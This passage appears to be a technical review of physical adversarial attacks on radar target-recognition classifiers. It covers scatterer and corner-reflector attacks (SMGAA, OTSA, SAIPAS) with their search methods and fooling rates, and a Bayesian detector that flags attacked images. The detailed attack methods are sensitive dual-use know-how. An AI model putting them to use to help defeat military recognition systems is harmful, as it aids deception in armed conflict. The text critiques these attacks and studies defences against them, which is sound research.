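| ℓ | Length | Zero for a point-like scatterer, positive for a long one |
| φ₀ | Orientation | Gives the angle at which a long scatterer reflects most strongly |
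| γ | Aspect dependence | Makes the echo of a point-like scatterer vary slightly with viewing angle |

The first exponential gives the phase 4πr/λ from the earlier account of image formation, with the distance r written in terms of x, y and the viewing angle. The sinc factor describes the glint of a long edge. It equals 1 when the radar views the edge side-on and oscillates with decreasing amplitude as the view turns away.

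The value of α depends on the type of object. It is 1 for a trihedral or dihedral, 0.5 for a cylinder, 0 for a sphere and negative for the weak echoes that edges and corners diffract. It has little effect on an MSTAR image. Peng and colleagues took the centre frequency, 9.6 GHz, and the bandwidth, 0.59 GHz, from the dataset's files. At these settings, f differs from f₀ by at most about 3%, so changing α from 0 to 1 changes the strength of the echo by at most about 3%. When Peng and colleagues switched α among its five possible values after computing an attack, the fooling rate stayed constant.

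To draw the scatterer, a program calculates its echo for 85 frequencies and 85 viewing angles and rearranges the results onto a rectangular grid. It then reduces the values toward the grid's edges, pads the grid with zeros and applies an inverse Fourier transform. The phase of a point-like scatterer's echo changes steadily across the grid, and the transform turns this into a peak at the scatterer's position.

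With unlimited frequencies and viewing angles, the peak would be a single point. The radar covers only a narrow frequency band and about 3° of viewing angle, which blurs the peak to about 25 cm in range and 31 cm in azimuth and surrounds it with faint ripples called side lobes. The fading suppresses the ripples but widens the peak further. Since a pixel covers about 17 by 20 cm in this set-up, even a tiny reflector appears as a blob several pixels wide. The attacker can move the blob, brighten it or, with a long object, stretch it in azimuth, but can't draw an arbitrary pattern.

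### Searching for the best scatterers

Peng and colleagues called their method the Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Attack (SMGAA). It searches for the values of seven parameters per scatterer that most increase the classifier's loss. Three scatterers need 21 numbers, compared with 7,744 for noise on an 88 by 88 image. In 2021, Dang and colleagues had already used a parametric model in this way, but against an older kind of classifier with only two classes, and with a fooling rate of 42%.

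The search starts from 100 random sets of scatterers. Each scatterer gets a random type, such as a trihedral or a cylinder, and a random position on the vehicle or in its shadow. The program calculates how the loss changes with each parameter and takes a step of random size in the direction that raises it. It always keeps a step that raises the loss and keeps other steps half the time, because a search that accepts only improvements tends to get stuck. The search runs for up to 90 rounds, and the goal is to push the classifier's probability for the correct vehicle type below 10%.

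Besides the number of scatterers, the main limits are on brightness and length. No scatterer may be brighter than the brightest point in the original image or longer than five pixels, about a metre. The scatterers start on the vehicle or in its shadow, but they need not stay there.

Peng and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 images, 100 of each vehicle type, that all eight networks had classified correctly. One scatterer fooled the networks on 53.7% of images on average, two on 77.1% and three on 87.2%. For AConvNet the rates were 60.4%, 82.4% and 91.9%. MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool, but three scatterers fooled it on 74.8% of images.

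After a successful attack, AConvNet gave the wrong vehicle type an average probability of 86.5% with one added scatterer and 91.0% with three. These probabilities are high partly because the search is designed to push the correct type's probability below 10%. Even so, an analyst who relied on the classifier's probabilities would usually get no warning of the error.

All these results assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier, including its weights. When Peng and colleagues computed three scatterers on one network and tested them on another, the average fooling rate was only 25.7%, even though both networks were trained on the same MSTAR images. In a separate experiment, they used their attack to train a more resistant classifier.

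### Few pixels, large changes

A noise attack such as FGSM changes nearly all of the 7,744 pixels in an 88 by 88 image. A scatterer's side lobes also reach across the whole image in principle, but they are extremely faint, so Peng and colleagues counted the pixels that hold 99% of the added energy. The last column below is calculated from the average size of the changes they report for images of this size.

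| Scatterers | Average fooling rate | Pixels with 99% of the energy | Share of the image | Root-mean-square change over the whole image (grey levels of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.7% | 50 | 0.6% | 8.3 |
| 2 | 77.1% | 79 | 1.0% | 9.5 |
| 3 | 87.2% | 96 | 1.2% | 10.4 |

A scatterer attack thus changes only about a hundredth of the image, but averaged over the whole image, one scatterer alters the brightness about as much as the noise attacks that Zhang and colleagues measured, most of which changed it by 7 to 9 grey levels. The scatterer concentrates this change in about 50 pixels, so each of them changes by roughly 100 grey levels.

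The comparison between scatterers and noise depends on how the attacks are matched. Peng and colleagues limited PGD to the average change per pixel that a scatterer causes, about 0.8 grey levels, and PGD then fooled AConvNet on only 2.3% of images. But a scatterer has far more energy than noise at this level. With a limit of 4 grey levels, PGD cut the same network's accuracy to 41.9%. When Peng and colleagues instead matched the attacks by energy, their speckle-variant attack fooled the eight networks on 80.0% of images, compared with 53.7% for a single scatterer. With three scatterers, the two attacks were about equal. Restricting an attack to plausible objects therefore weakens it somewhat when it adds very few of them.

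Long scatterers worked best. In a smaller test with one scatterer, long types such as dihedrals and cylinders achieved an average fooling rate of 57.5%, well above the point-like types, probably because they alter more pixels. This is inconvenient for an attacker, because a long edge produces a strong echo only when it faces the radar almost directly, while the trihedral, the usual corner reflector, is point-like and reflects strongly over a wide range of angles.

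However, the brightness limit may understate the threat. Radar software often rescales each image so that its brightest pixel has a fixed value, so a reflector brighter than the vehicle also makes the vehicle look dimmer. In the smaller test, letting one scatterer exceed the vehicle's brightest point by 0.5 decibels raised the average fooling rate from 45.6% to 69.0%, and allowing 1.5 decibels raised it to 79.3%.

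### Scatterers in the shadow

In the smaller test, a single scatterer fooled the networks on 45.6% of images when it started on the vehicle or in its shadow, and on 20.9% when it started on the surrounding ground. Peng and colleagues also mapped where successful scatterers ended up, and found that the most vulnerable areas were mainly the parts in radar shadow, both on the vehicle and behind it, along with the vehicle's sides.

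Scatterers added to the ground have a weak effect, even though many MSTAR classifiers use the ground as a clue. One spot leaves most of the grass unchanged, while a warp or a noise pattern can disturb all of it at once. A spot in the shadow breaks up a dark area that outlines the vehicle. Peng and colleagues suggest that the networks have learned something about the vehicle's structure and react strongly when it seems to change.

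But a corner reflector in the shadow receives almost no signal, so it can't send back a strong echo. Ye and colleagues (2023) make this objection, and Lemeire and colleagues conclude that SMGAA is "not guaranteed to be physically realizable" for the same reason. The scattering model allows this mistake because it calculates the echo of an illuminated object without accounting for what stands in front of it.

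The objection applies fully to objects on the ground, but less to raised ones. If a vehicle is 2.4 m tall and the radar beam comes down at 15°, the shadow on the ground is about 9 m long, but the shaded space gets lower with distance from the vehicle and is only 1.3 m high four metres behind it. A reflector on a stand slightly taller than that would catch the beam, and its spot would appear inside the shadow, displaced about 0.4 m toward the radar by layover. So real reflectors could produce some of the spots that SMGAA proposes. The method doesn't identify which ones, because its model is two-dimensional and gives the scatterer no height. A stand behind the vehicle would also be useless if the radar came from another side.

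### Keeping the scatterers on the vehicle

Ye and colleagues responded with the On-Target Scatterer Attack (OTSA), which allows scatterers only on the vehicle, not in the shadow behind it. The scatterers can therefore travel with the vehicle, and unlike a shadow, their permitted area doesn't move when the viewing direction changes.

The attack uses the same scattering model and the same parameter limits as SMGAA, but it adds a reward for staying on the vehicle. It maximises

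loss + (10/N) · Σ S(xᵢ, yᵢ)

where S is the position score of scatterer i:

S(x, y) = min(Σ exp(−d²/2σ²), 0.5)

The sum in S runs over all vehicle pixels, d is the scatterer's distance from each one, and σ is 0.4 pixels. An existing set of MSTAR labels marks pixels as vehicle, shadow or background.

The sum is at least 0.5 anywhere on the vehicle, so the cap gives every position there the same score, and the search can move scatterers within the vehicle solely to fool the classifier. Outside the vehicle the score drops steeply. Near a straight edge, it falls to about 0.05 one pixel beyond the outermost vehicle pixel, where the slope still moves the scatterer back. Two pixels out, both score and slope are practically zero, so a scatterer there would not be moved back. It is therefore important to start the search with every scatterer on the vehicle. The search stops once all of them are on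 the vehicle and the classifier's probability for the correct type is low, for example below 10%.

Ye and colleagues compared OTSA with SMGAA on 100 images and nine classifiers. Before scoring either attack, they removed any scatterer that wasn't on the vehicle, and OTSA had the higher success rates. This rule put SMGAA at a disadvantage because SMGAA doesn't restrict its scatterers to the vehicle, so they were often removed. The comparison establishes that an attacker should restrict scatterers to the vehicle during the search rather than afterwards, but it doesn't show that OTSA is the stronger attack when each method's scatterers are left where it placed them.

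The clearest figures for OTSA come from a later paper, *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2024), which reports the accuracy of three classifiers. The paper describes them as Bayesian networks because its main purpose is to detect such attacks. LConvNet is a larger version of AConvNet.

| Scatterers added | Accuracy of AConvNet | Accuracy of AlexNet | Accuracy of LConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|
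| None | 97.3% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| 1 | 47.7% | 41.7% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 22.2% | 15.6% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 17.1% | 12.8% |

Adding one scatterer cuts the accuracy of each network by more than half. With three scatterers, AConvNet does slightly worse than guessing among ten types. LConvNet's extra size gives it no clear advantage. It is the least accurate of the three networks with one scatterer and slightly more accurate than AConvNet with three scatterers.

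These figures also roughly indicate how much SMGAA depended on the shadow. Dividing each drop in accuracy by the accuracy without an attack gives approximate fooling rates of 51%, 84% and 92% for OTSA on AConvNet, compared with 60%, 82% and 92% for SMGAA on its own AConvNet. On AlexNet, OTSA reached about 57%, 77% and 82%, and SMGAA 67%, 87% and 93%. Differences of a few points mean little because the two teams trained their networks separately and the later ones are Bayesian. But if SMGAA's 2022 results had come mainly from physically impossible positions behind the vehicle, OTSA should have done far worse. The restriction seems to lower the fooling rate by about ten points in some cases and not at all in others.

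OTSA addresses only part of the shadow criticism. A vehicle also casts shadows on itself. A turret can hide the deck behind it, and the far side of the hull gets no direct beam. Peng and colleagues found vulnerable areas in these shadowed places. OTSA gives every vehicle pixel the same score, whether or not the radar illuminates it, so it can still place a strong reflector where little signal arrives.

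### What "realistic" still leaves out

Both attacks also add the scatterer's brightness to the brightness already in the image, a simplification that is more serious when the scatterers are on the vehicle. Peng and colleagues justify it by the linearity of the Fourier transform, but that argument holds only for the complex image, before the processor takes the magnitude. Real echoes add as waves and can partly cancel.

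Suppose the vehicle and the reflector would each produce a brightness of 0.5 in the same pixel. The attacks add the two brightnesses and predict 1. The true value can be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the phase difference, and is about 0.7 if the waves are a quarter of a cycle apart. At MSTAR's wavelength, moving the reflector 8 mm toward the radar reverses its phase. To be sure of producing the predicted spot, an attacker would have to know the phase of the vehicle's own echo and place the reflector with millimetre precision. The simple sum is more accurate in the shadow, where there is little echo to interfere with, than on the bright parts of the vehicle, where OTSA may put its scatterers.

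Both methods also compute the scatterers for one particular image and then add them to that same image. A real attacker must fix the reflectors in place before the radar takes its picture, and would at best have an older image, taken from a slightly different angle and with different speckle. The scatterers remain effective under a little random noise, with a single scatterer still reaching a fooling rate of 53.7% in tests by Peng and colleagues. A change of angle is harder to withstand, because it alters the vehicle's own bright points as well as the strength of the reflector. A simple test on MSTAR would be to add scatterers computed for one image to the next image, taken about a degree away.

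Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their attack covers only fixed viewing directions and stationary vehicles. Lemeire and colleagues criticise the earlier physical attacks for assuming that the attacker knows the radar's viewing angle and can point each reflector straight at the radar. Their attack drops this assumption and calculates the echo from the reflector's actual plates.

Both attacks also leave out height, and Ye and colleagues plan to replace the flat model with a three-dimensional one. The components for such a model exist in *GTD-based Scattering Models for Bistatic SAR*, where Rigling and Moses give three-dimensional models for six basic shapes, including the trihedral, the dihedral and the flat plate, and find that they compare well with detailed simulations. A three-dimensional model could put a reflector on top of a turret instead of at a point on a flat map. It would still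 treat each reflector as separate from the vehicle, although a metal plate bolted to a hull covers part of the hull and creates new bounces between the two.

An attacker also can't build a reflector directly from the search output, because the amplitude A doesn't correspond to a reflector of known size. A is relative to the brightness of the image, which MSTAR stores on an arbitrary scale, as Lemeire and colleagues note. Peng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an attacker wouldn't need carefully engineered materials, because they found that the fooling rate stays stable when a scatterer's brightness, position, length or orientation changes within a fairly narrow range. However, they measured this tolerance with the same simplified model and left real-world testing to future work.

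## Simulated corner reflectors that work from unknown viewing angles

The crew of a vehicle can't be sure which direction a hostile radar will image it from. SMGAA and the on-target attack of Ye and colleagues both compute their scatterers for one image taken from one direction. SAIPAS (Simulated Aspect-angle-Invariant Physical Adversarial SAR attack), which Lemeire and colleagues published in November 2025 and revised in 2026, instead searches for one arrangement of corner reflectors that fools a classifier from as many directions as possible.

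### Why the viewing angle matters

A trihedral reflector sends a strong echo back only to a radar within a sector about 90° wide, and the echo weakens toward the sector's edges. A radar behind the reflector receives almost nothing. The vehicle's own bright points also change with viewing angle, so even if the reflector's bright spot changes the classifier's decision in one image, it may have no effect in an image taken from another angle.

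Lemeire and colleagues measured the combined effect with a single reflector. They pointed it at the radar's expected position and used one image of the vehicle to search for the best place to put it. The fooling rate was 99.2% when the radar viewed the vehicle from exactly the expected direction, but fell to 47.3% when the direction could differ by up to 45°. The 99.2% is a best case because they tested each attack on the same image they had used in the search. An attacker might come close to that rate against a satellite, whose orbit is predictable, but a drone can approach from any side.

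### One arrangement for many views

In the main version of SAIPAS, the attacker knows the classifier's weights and the radar's technical specifications, but not the radar's viewing direction. The attack is untargeted. Trihedral reflectors suit it because they are cheap, need no power and return a bright, compact spot.

Each reflector is described by three numbers, two for its position on a flat plan of the scene and one for its tilt, which sets how far upward it points. The reflectors face in evenly spaced compass directions, so four of them point 90° apart and together cover the full circle. The direction of the first fixes the directions of the others and adds only one more number, so 13 numbers describe an arrangement of four.

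Ideally, the classifier would be wrong from every direction. No search can check infinitely many directions, and a plain right-or-wrong result gives it no hint of how close it is to success. SAIPAS therefore takes a sample of N views and maximises the classifier's average loss over them:

J(Θ) = (1/N) · Σ L(f(xₙ + rₙ(Θ)), y)

Θ stands for the numbers that describe the arrangement, xₙ is the clean image from view n, and rₙ(Θ) is the simulated image of the reflectors from the same view. L is the loss, given the true label y.

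Averaging the loss over views favours arrangements that work from many sides, but a higher average does not always mean that more views are fooled. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct type, and it keeps growing after the classifier has gone wrong. Lowering that probability from 1% to 0.01% in a view where the classifier is already fooled adds about as much to the sum as lowering it from 99% to 1% in a new view. The search may therefore raise the loss in easy views at the expense of hard ones.

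The clean images come from MSTAR. For each vehicle type, the search uses images about 10° apart, and the rest form the test set. The reflectors must stay in the same place relative to the vehicle as the view turns, but the vehicle isn't always exactly in the middle of the frame. Lemeire and colleagues therefore rotate all the images of a vehicle to a common orientation, average them, and draw a box around the bright area. They then fit a box of the same size to each image. MSTAR has no reference boxes, so they could check the fit only by eye.

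They compared four search methods that need no gradients, giving each the same number of trials. A genetic algorithm had the highest fooling rate, 63.6%, compared with 48.6% for the runner-up. The genetic algorithm keeps 40 arrangements at a time, combines and randomly alters them, and repeats this for 60 rounds. Tuning it and letting it set the reflectors' orientations raised the rate to 69.1%. Some of that gain may be luck, because they chose the settings with the highest fooling rate from several they tried.

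### Simulating the echo

A radar wave can bounce off one, two or all three of a trihedral's plates before it returns. Each possible order of bounces is a separate route, which gives 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 routes, and the program calculates an echo for each. It treats the earlier plates on a route as mirrors to find which part of the last plate the wave reaches. It then adds up the waves that the electric currents in that part send back. The method builds on one that Polycarpou and colleagues published in 1995. Lemeire and colleagues say the 1995 method's predictions agree closely with measurements.

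The simulated radar flies past in a straight line. For each pulse, the program delays the echo by the round-trip travel time and keeps the horizontally polarised part, as the MSTAR radar did. The usual processing chain then focuses the echoes into a spot, weighting the data to keep the side lobes faint. Taking the magnitude gives an image of the reflectors, which the program can combine with the MSTAR image of the vehicle from the same direction.

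In this model, the spot's brightness depends on the size of the plates and how they face the radar, which is an advance on the free amplitude in SMGAA. But because MSTAR's brightness scale is arbitrary, one can't tell from the images how bright a reflector with 30 cm edges would look beside one of the tanks. Lemeire and colleagues set the scale so that such a reflector, viewed head-on, reaches half the brightness of a vehicle's brightest pixel, averaged over the ten types at their brightest angles. The true value could be higher or lower. Plate size matters a great deal because the amplitude of a trihedral's echo grows with the square of its edge length.

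### What the reflectors achieve

The table gives the average fooling rate over the ten vehicle types, with AConvNet as the classifier.

| Arrangement | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Four reflectors, full search | 69.1% |
| Four, with fixed tilts | 64.8% |
| Four, with fixed compass directions | 60.0% |
| Four, with fixed tilts and directions | 59.8% |
| Four, with each direction chosen separately | 47.3% |
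| Four, with random positions and tilts | 7.4% |
| Three reflectors | 40.7% |
| Eight reflectors | 82.2% |

With four reflectors, generally only one is visible to the radar at a time, so the 69.1% rate is roughly the effect of one visible reflector. With eight, at least two are always visible. Three reflectors leave a quarter of the circle uncovered. If they worked as well as the four wherever they were visible and had no effect elsewhere, the rate would be about 52%. The actual rate was 40.7%, so they also did worse within their own sectors.

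Letting the search choose each direction separately lowered the rate from 69.1% to 47.3%. Evenly spaced directions were still allowed, so the best possible arrangement can't have been worse. The search must have missed good solutions, and Lemeire and colleagues suggest that it got stuck in local optima. Even 69.1% may therefore be below what four reflectors could achieve in this simulation.

For the 2S1 howitzer, the fooling rate was 72.9% on the views used in the search and 71.0% on the others, so the arrangement also worked between the sampled angles. With views 90° apart, the average rate for the ten types dropped to 37.0%. Sampling every 10° is demanding for a real attacker, who would have to measure or simulate 36 radar images of the vehicle for each depression angle, whereas MSTAR already contains them.

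At a rate of 69.1%, the classifier still gives the right name in about three views out of ten. If errors from well-separated directions were independent, two radar passes would both give a wrong name 48% of the time, and three passes would all do so 33% of the time. The errors may well be related, which would make repeat passes less useful. But two passes might also give two different wrong names, and that disagreement would be a warning.

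### What the random control proves

To test whether any bright object could fool a classifier trained on clean images, Lemeire and colleagues chose the positions and tilts of four reflectors at random, keeping their directions 90° apart. The fooling rate was only 7.4%, compared with 69.1% when a search was used to set the positions and tilts. Both setups had the same number and size of reflectors and the same coverage of the circle, so the higher rate depends on where the reflectors are and how they are tilted, not just on the extra bright spots.

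The control doesn't establish how precise the placement has to be. An MSTAR image covers about 25 by 25 m, and a tank takes up roughly 25 square metres, or 4% of the image. If the random positions ranged over the whole image, nearly all the reflectors landed on open grass, where Peng and colleagues had already found that scatterers were less effective. Some random tilts would also have pointed a reflector well away from the radar and weakened its echo.

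A stricter control would place the reflectors at random on the vehicle or right beside it, all tilted toward the radar. If that fooled the classifier on, for example, 40% of images, much of the attack's success would require no computation. The existing results suggest that position matters more than fine-tuning the angles. Searching over positions alone, with sensible fixed tilts and directions, achieved a 59.8% success rate, and also adjusting the angles added about nine points.

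### Other networks

Reflectors computed on AConvNet fooled AlexNet on 76.9% of images, more than they fooled AConvNet itself. Three SMGAA scatterers transferred between networks at an average rate of only 25.7%. The reflectors may transfer better because averaging over many views removes positions that exploit the details of a single image, and two networks are less likely to respond to such details in the same way.

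Lemeire and colleagues also tested DenseNet-121, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50, but arrangements computed on networks other than AConvNet were less effective when used against a different network. MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool, whichever network the attacker used to compute the arrangement. It was also the hardest to fool in the SMGAA experiments, so something in its design may help.

AlexNet may be easy to disturb. The random control applies to AConvNet, and randomly placed reflectors might fool AlexNet more often than 7.4% of the time. Running the same control on AlexNet would show whether they do. All five networks were also trained on MSTAR, which makes transfer easier.

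### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation has no shadows, so every reflector returns its full echo even when a vehicle blocks the radar's view of it. At a depression angle of 15°, a vehicle 2.4 m tall would completely hide a 30 cm reflector on the ground up to nearly 8 m behind it. A reflector that faces away from the vehicle avoids this problem, but one that faces across the vehicle would lose much of its 90° sector. Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the coverage.

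Mounting the reflectors on the roof would avoid most of the shadow, but the flat plan gives them no height. On a roof 2.4 m high, layover would shift the spot toward the radar by about 0.6 m (roughly three pixels) at a depression angle of 15° and by 2.4 m at 45°. The direction of this shift relative to the vehicle changes with the viewing angle, so no single position on a flat plan can reproduce it.

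The model also omits waves that bounce between the reflector and the hull, which could add echoes or change existing ones. Lemeire and colleagues describe the steps in an order that suggests the program adds brightness values after taking the magnitude, as SMGAA and OTSA do. If so, it doesn't account for the two echoes partly cancelling, and an attacker who doesn't know the radar's direction can't control the phase between them. Repeating the test with random phases would show how much this omission affects the results.

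Here, "unknown viewing angle" mostly means unknown compass direction. For seven of the ten vehicle types, MSTAR has images only at depression angles of 15° and 17°. The other three, the 2S1, the BRDM-2 and the ZSU-23/4, also appear at 30° and 45°.

The tests also include images from the classifier's training set, which Lemeire and colleagues kept so that the views would be closely spaced. Networks are usually more confident about images they trained on, so the attack may look slightly weaker than it would on new ones. A larger concern is that the search and the test use the same patch of ground, so a good result doesn't show that the arrangement would still work after the vehicle moved elsewhere.

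There are also practical problems. The search may put a reflector where it blocks a turret or an optical sensor. The search also assumes exact placement, a straight flight path and good knowledge of the radar, although Lemeire and colleagues had to estimate several of the MSTAR radar's settings from similar systems. If the reflectors are on the ground, someone has to set them up again when the vehicle moves.

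### Why the success rates can't be compared

SMGAA fooled AConvNet on 60.4% of images with one scatterer, and SAIPAS fooled it on 69.1% with about one reflector in view. SAIPAS's higher rate is surprising if the two rates measure the same thing, because SMGAA fits its scatterer to each image, while SAIPAS has to find one arrangement for all of them.

Lemeire and colleagues decline to compare their fooling rates with those of earlier physical attacks. Fooling rates show which of two noise attacks is stronger when both use the same budget ε, but simulated objects have no common budget. Each paper sets its own rules for how bright an object may be, where it may stand and how its echo appears in the image. Loose rules make a high rate easy to reach but the attack less realistic. Even the 99.2% for a known viewing angle, the one case in which the attacker knows as much as in the earlier work,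 was obtained under different rules.

Their reasoning is sound, but a fair comparison is possible. A researcher could place identical 30 cm reflectors at the positions from each method, simulate the echoes with the same program, and turn the view a few degrees at a time to see how quickly each attack stops working. This would be more informative than ranking the published percentages.

### Evidence from real radars

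Lemeire and colleagues validated SAIPAS only in simulation. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published flight test of such an attack with real reflectors, a real radar and a classifier, though armed forces may have run secret trials.

In this literature, "physical" usually means tested in a simulator. *SAR-PATT* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports average fooling rates between 67% and 98% "in the physical world" for three vehicles, but it measured them in RaySAR, a program that traces radar rays through 3D models. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) uses the same simulator to change how strongly an object's surfaces scatter radar waves, and reports that the attack transfers across classifiers and angles. *SAR-PAA* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) uses corner reflectors about the same size as those in SAIPAS, but for a known viewing angle.

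Newer work on ships has the same gap. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) propose a jamming signal that would dim parts of a ship's image. Their pattern cut a ship detector's mean average precision, a score lowered by missed ships and false alarms, from about 97% to 37%. But they subtracted the pattern from stored images and transmitted no signal.

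The best-supported step in the attack is the echo of a single trihedral reflector, which has been measured. What happens when the reflector stands beside a metal vehicle, and how the classifier responds to the resulting image, have not been measured. A modest trial could test both. An aircraft would image a parked vehicle from several directions, first without reflectors, then with reflectors placed at random, and finally with reflectors in the computed positions. The random placement is essential because, without it, a misclassification caused by the new scene or the extra metal could be wrongly attributed to the computed positions.

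### Decoys

Armies already use physical objects to mislead radar, but most of these are decoys unrelated to adversarial examples. *Le renseignement militaire ukrainien sollicite Iceye face aux nouveaux leurres radar russes* (Intelligence Online, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence was seeing more false positives (apparent targets that weren't real) in SAR satellite images of high-value sites. Its summary attributes the rise to a new generation of Russian decoys. The Russian manufacturer Rusbal now makes inflatable vehicles with a treated skin that gives a credible radar signature. The summary mentions no computed perturbations, and the increase isn't evidence that anyone has used them.

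A decoy imitates a target where there is none. Because it resembles the real thing, it can deceive a human analyst as well as a classifier, and its maker doesn't need to know which software the other side uses. SAIPAS is meant to make the classifier mislabel a real vehicle. A person viewing the same image might still recognise the vehicle, with an odd bright dot on or near it.

Training a classifier to ignore computed reflectors wouldn't help against an inflatable tank that returns the echoes of a real one, because the classifier has learned to label such images as tanks. Detecting the decoy requires other information, such as an image from another sensor or a different radar mode. According to Intelligence Online, Ukraine has turned to its satellite supplier, ICEYE, to discuss how the radar acquires its images.

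## A Bayesian classifier that flags attacked radar images

The SMGAA experiments showed that added scatterers can make an ordinary classifier highly confident in the wrong label. At the 2024 IEEE Radar Conference, Ye and colleagues, who had designed the on-target attack OTSA a year earlier, proposed a way to detect such errors rather than prevent them. Their paper, *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, describes a Bayesian neural network that runs several times on each image and alerts a human analyst when the runs disagree.

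### Weights that vary from run to run

Training an ordinary network gives each weight a single fixed value. With the layer sizes that Ye and colleagues list, AConvNet has about 371,000 weights, and many different settings of them would fit the 2,747 MSTAR training images almost equally well. A Bayesian neural network represents these alternatives with a probability distribution over the weights.

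The distribution starts as a prior, P(w), which assigns a probability to each setting w before training. Bayes' theorem then updates it with the training data D:

P(w | D) = P(D | w) · P(w) / P(D)

The result, P(w | D), is the posterior. Settings that predict the training labels well gain probability, and the others lose it.

Calculating P(D) exactly would mean adding up the contributions of every possible setting of the weights, which is out of reach for a network of this size. Ye and colleagues therefore use variational inference, a standard approximation. It takes a simple kind of distribution, q(w), and adjusts it until it resembles the posterior. A common choice for q is a separate bell curve for each weight, with a mean and a standard deviation, which would give AConvNet about 742,000 numbers to learn instead of 371,000. Training maximises

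E_q[ln P(D | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ P(w))

The first term is high when weights drawn from q predict the training labels well. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much q differs from the prior. Without it, the bell curves would tend to shrink toward single values, turning the network into an ordinary one.

To classify an image x, the program draws a complete set of weights from q, runs the network and records the probability of each vehicle type. It does this T times with fresh weights and averages the results:

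P(y | x) ≈ (1/T) · Σ P(y | x, wᵢ)

The classifier outputs the type with the highest average probability. Ye and colleagues don't state the value of T. T runs take T times as much computation as one, and the value of T also affects how much the uncertainty measure varies from one attempt to the next.

The Bayesian version can be nearly as accurate as an ordinary classifier on clean images. The three networks in the 2024 paper scored 97.1 to 98.4%, about as high as ordinary MSTAR classifiers. In another project, *Improved explainability through uncertainty estimation in automatic target recognition of SAR images*, the Bayesian network scored 93.1% and a similar ordinary network scored 96.8%.

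### Measuring disagreement

The alarm depends on a quantity called mutual information, which builds on entropy. The entropy of a prediction p is

H(p) = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability of vehicle type j. It is zero when one type has all the probability. When ten types share the probability equally, it reaches its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms).

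High entropy can have two causes. The image itself may be ambiguous, so that any well-trained network would split its probability between two types. Or the network may have learned too little about images of this kind, so that different plausible weights give different answers. Researchers call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information isolates the epistemic part by subtracting the average entropy of the individual runs from the entropy of the averaged prediction:

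I = H((1/T) · Σ pᵢ) − (1/T) · Σ H(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the prediction from run i. Three cases show how the formula behaves when there are only two vehicle types, A and B, and the true type is A.

| Probabilities of A and B in each run | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 in every run | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 99/1 in half the runs, 1/99 in the other half | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
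| 1/99 in every run | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

Mutual information is zero when every run gives 50/50, because the runs agree even though the classifier can't tell the types apart. If half the runs strongly favour A and the rest strongly favour B, the averaged prediction is still 50/50, but mutual information is close to its maximum. If every run gives the wrong type 99%, mutual information is zero again, so it doesn't flag this confident error.

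Mutual information rises even if only a few runs disagree with the rest. If nine runs in ten give B a probability of 99% and one gives it 1%, the averaged prediction is about 89% for B, and mutual information is 0.29 nats. An analyst who saw only the 89% might accept the label.

Ye and colleagues took this use of mutual information from *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018), by Smith and Gal. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance, so it doesn't quite capture what a network has failed to learn. For example, a model that has seen no data and treats every probability of A, from 0 to 1, as equally likely has a mutual information of only 0.19 nats. A model split evenly between "certainly A" and "certainly B" scores 0.69, although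 it has ruled out every probability in between. An attacked radar image must therefore make the runs contradict one another to trigger the alarm, and it isn't enough for every run to be uncertain.

### Why an attack might cause disagreement

Ye and colleagues expect the sampled networks to give different answers for attacked images because an attack pushes an image into a region that the training data did not cover. Every weight setting with a high posterior probability has to fit the training images, so the sampled networks give similar answers for images like those. For other images their answers can differ, much as several curves can pass through the same cluster of points and then spread apart beyond it.

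The project that compared Bayesian and ordinary radar classifiers gives the general idea some support. On images from outside its training distribution, the ordinary network made over-confident predictions, while the Bayesian network's confidence was low. But those images were unusual in themselves, whereas OTSA searches for changes that push the network toward one particular kind of error.

Attacks that transfer between networks may also evade this defence. The corner reflectors that Lemeire and colleagues computed on AConvNet also worked on AlexNet, which has a different design. Networks sampled from a single distribution have the same design and training images, so they probably have more weaknesses in common than AConvNet and AlexNet do. An attack that exploits a common weakness makes all the runs give the same wrong answer, so mutual information stays low.

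Variational inference may add to this problem, because it penalises q much more for including weights that are very unlikely under the posterior than for leaving out plausible ones. The approximation therefore tends to be too narrow, and the sampled networks too similar.

### The detection test

Ye and colleagues trained Bayesian versions of AConvNet, AlexNet and LConvNet on MSTAR. They enlarged the training set to 27,000 images by cropping 88-by-88-pixel patches from random positions in the original images. They tested on the central patch of each image.

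They ran OTSA with one, two and three scatterers against each network, giving nine tests, each with 500 clean images and 500 attacked ones. The detector computed the mutual information of every image and flagged those above a threshold θ as attacked. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of attacked images it flagged, and the false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of clean images it flagged.

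| False alarm rate | Detection rate across the nine tests |
|---|---|
| 10% | 66–86% |
| 20% | 81–92% |

Plotting one rate against the other for every possible threshold gives a curve. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The area was close to 0.9 in all nine tests, so the result doesn't depend on one network or one number of scatterers.

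However, the paper does not compare mutual information with simpler alarms. An ordinary network could flag images for which its highest probability is unusually low, and a Bayesian network could use the entropy of its averaged prediction without subtracting anything. Without knowing how well these alarms perform, one can't tell how much of the 0.9 comes from the Bayesian method.

### Setting the threshold

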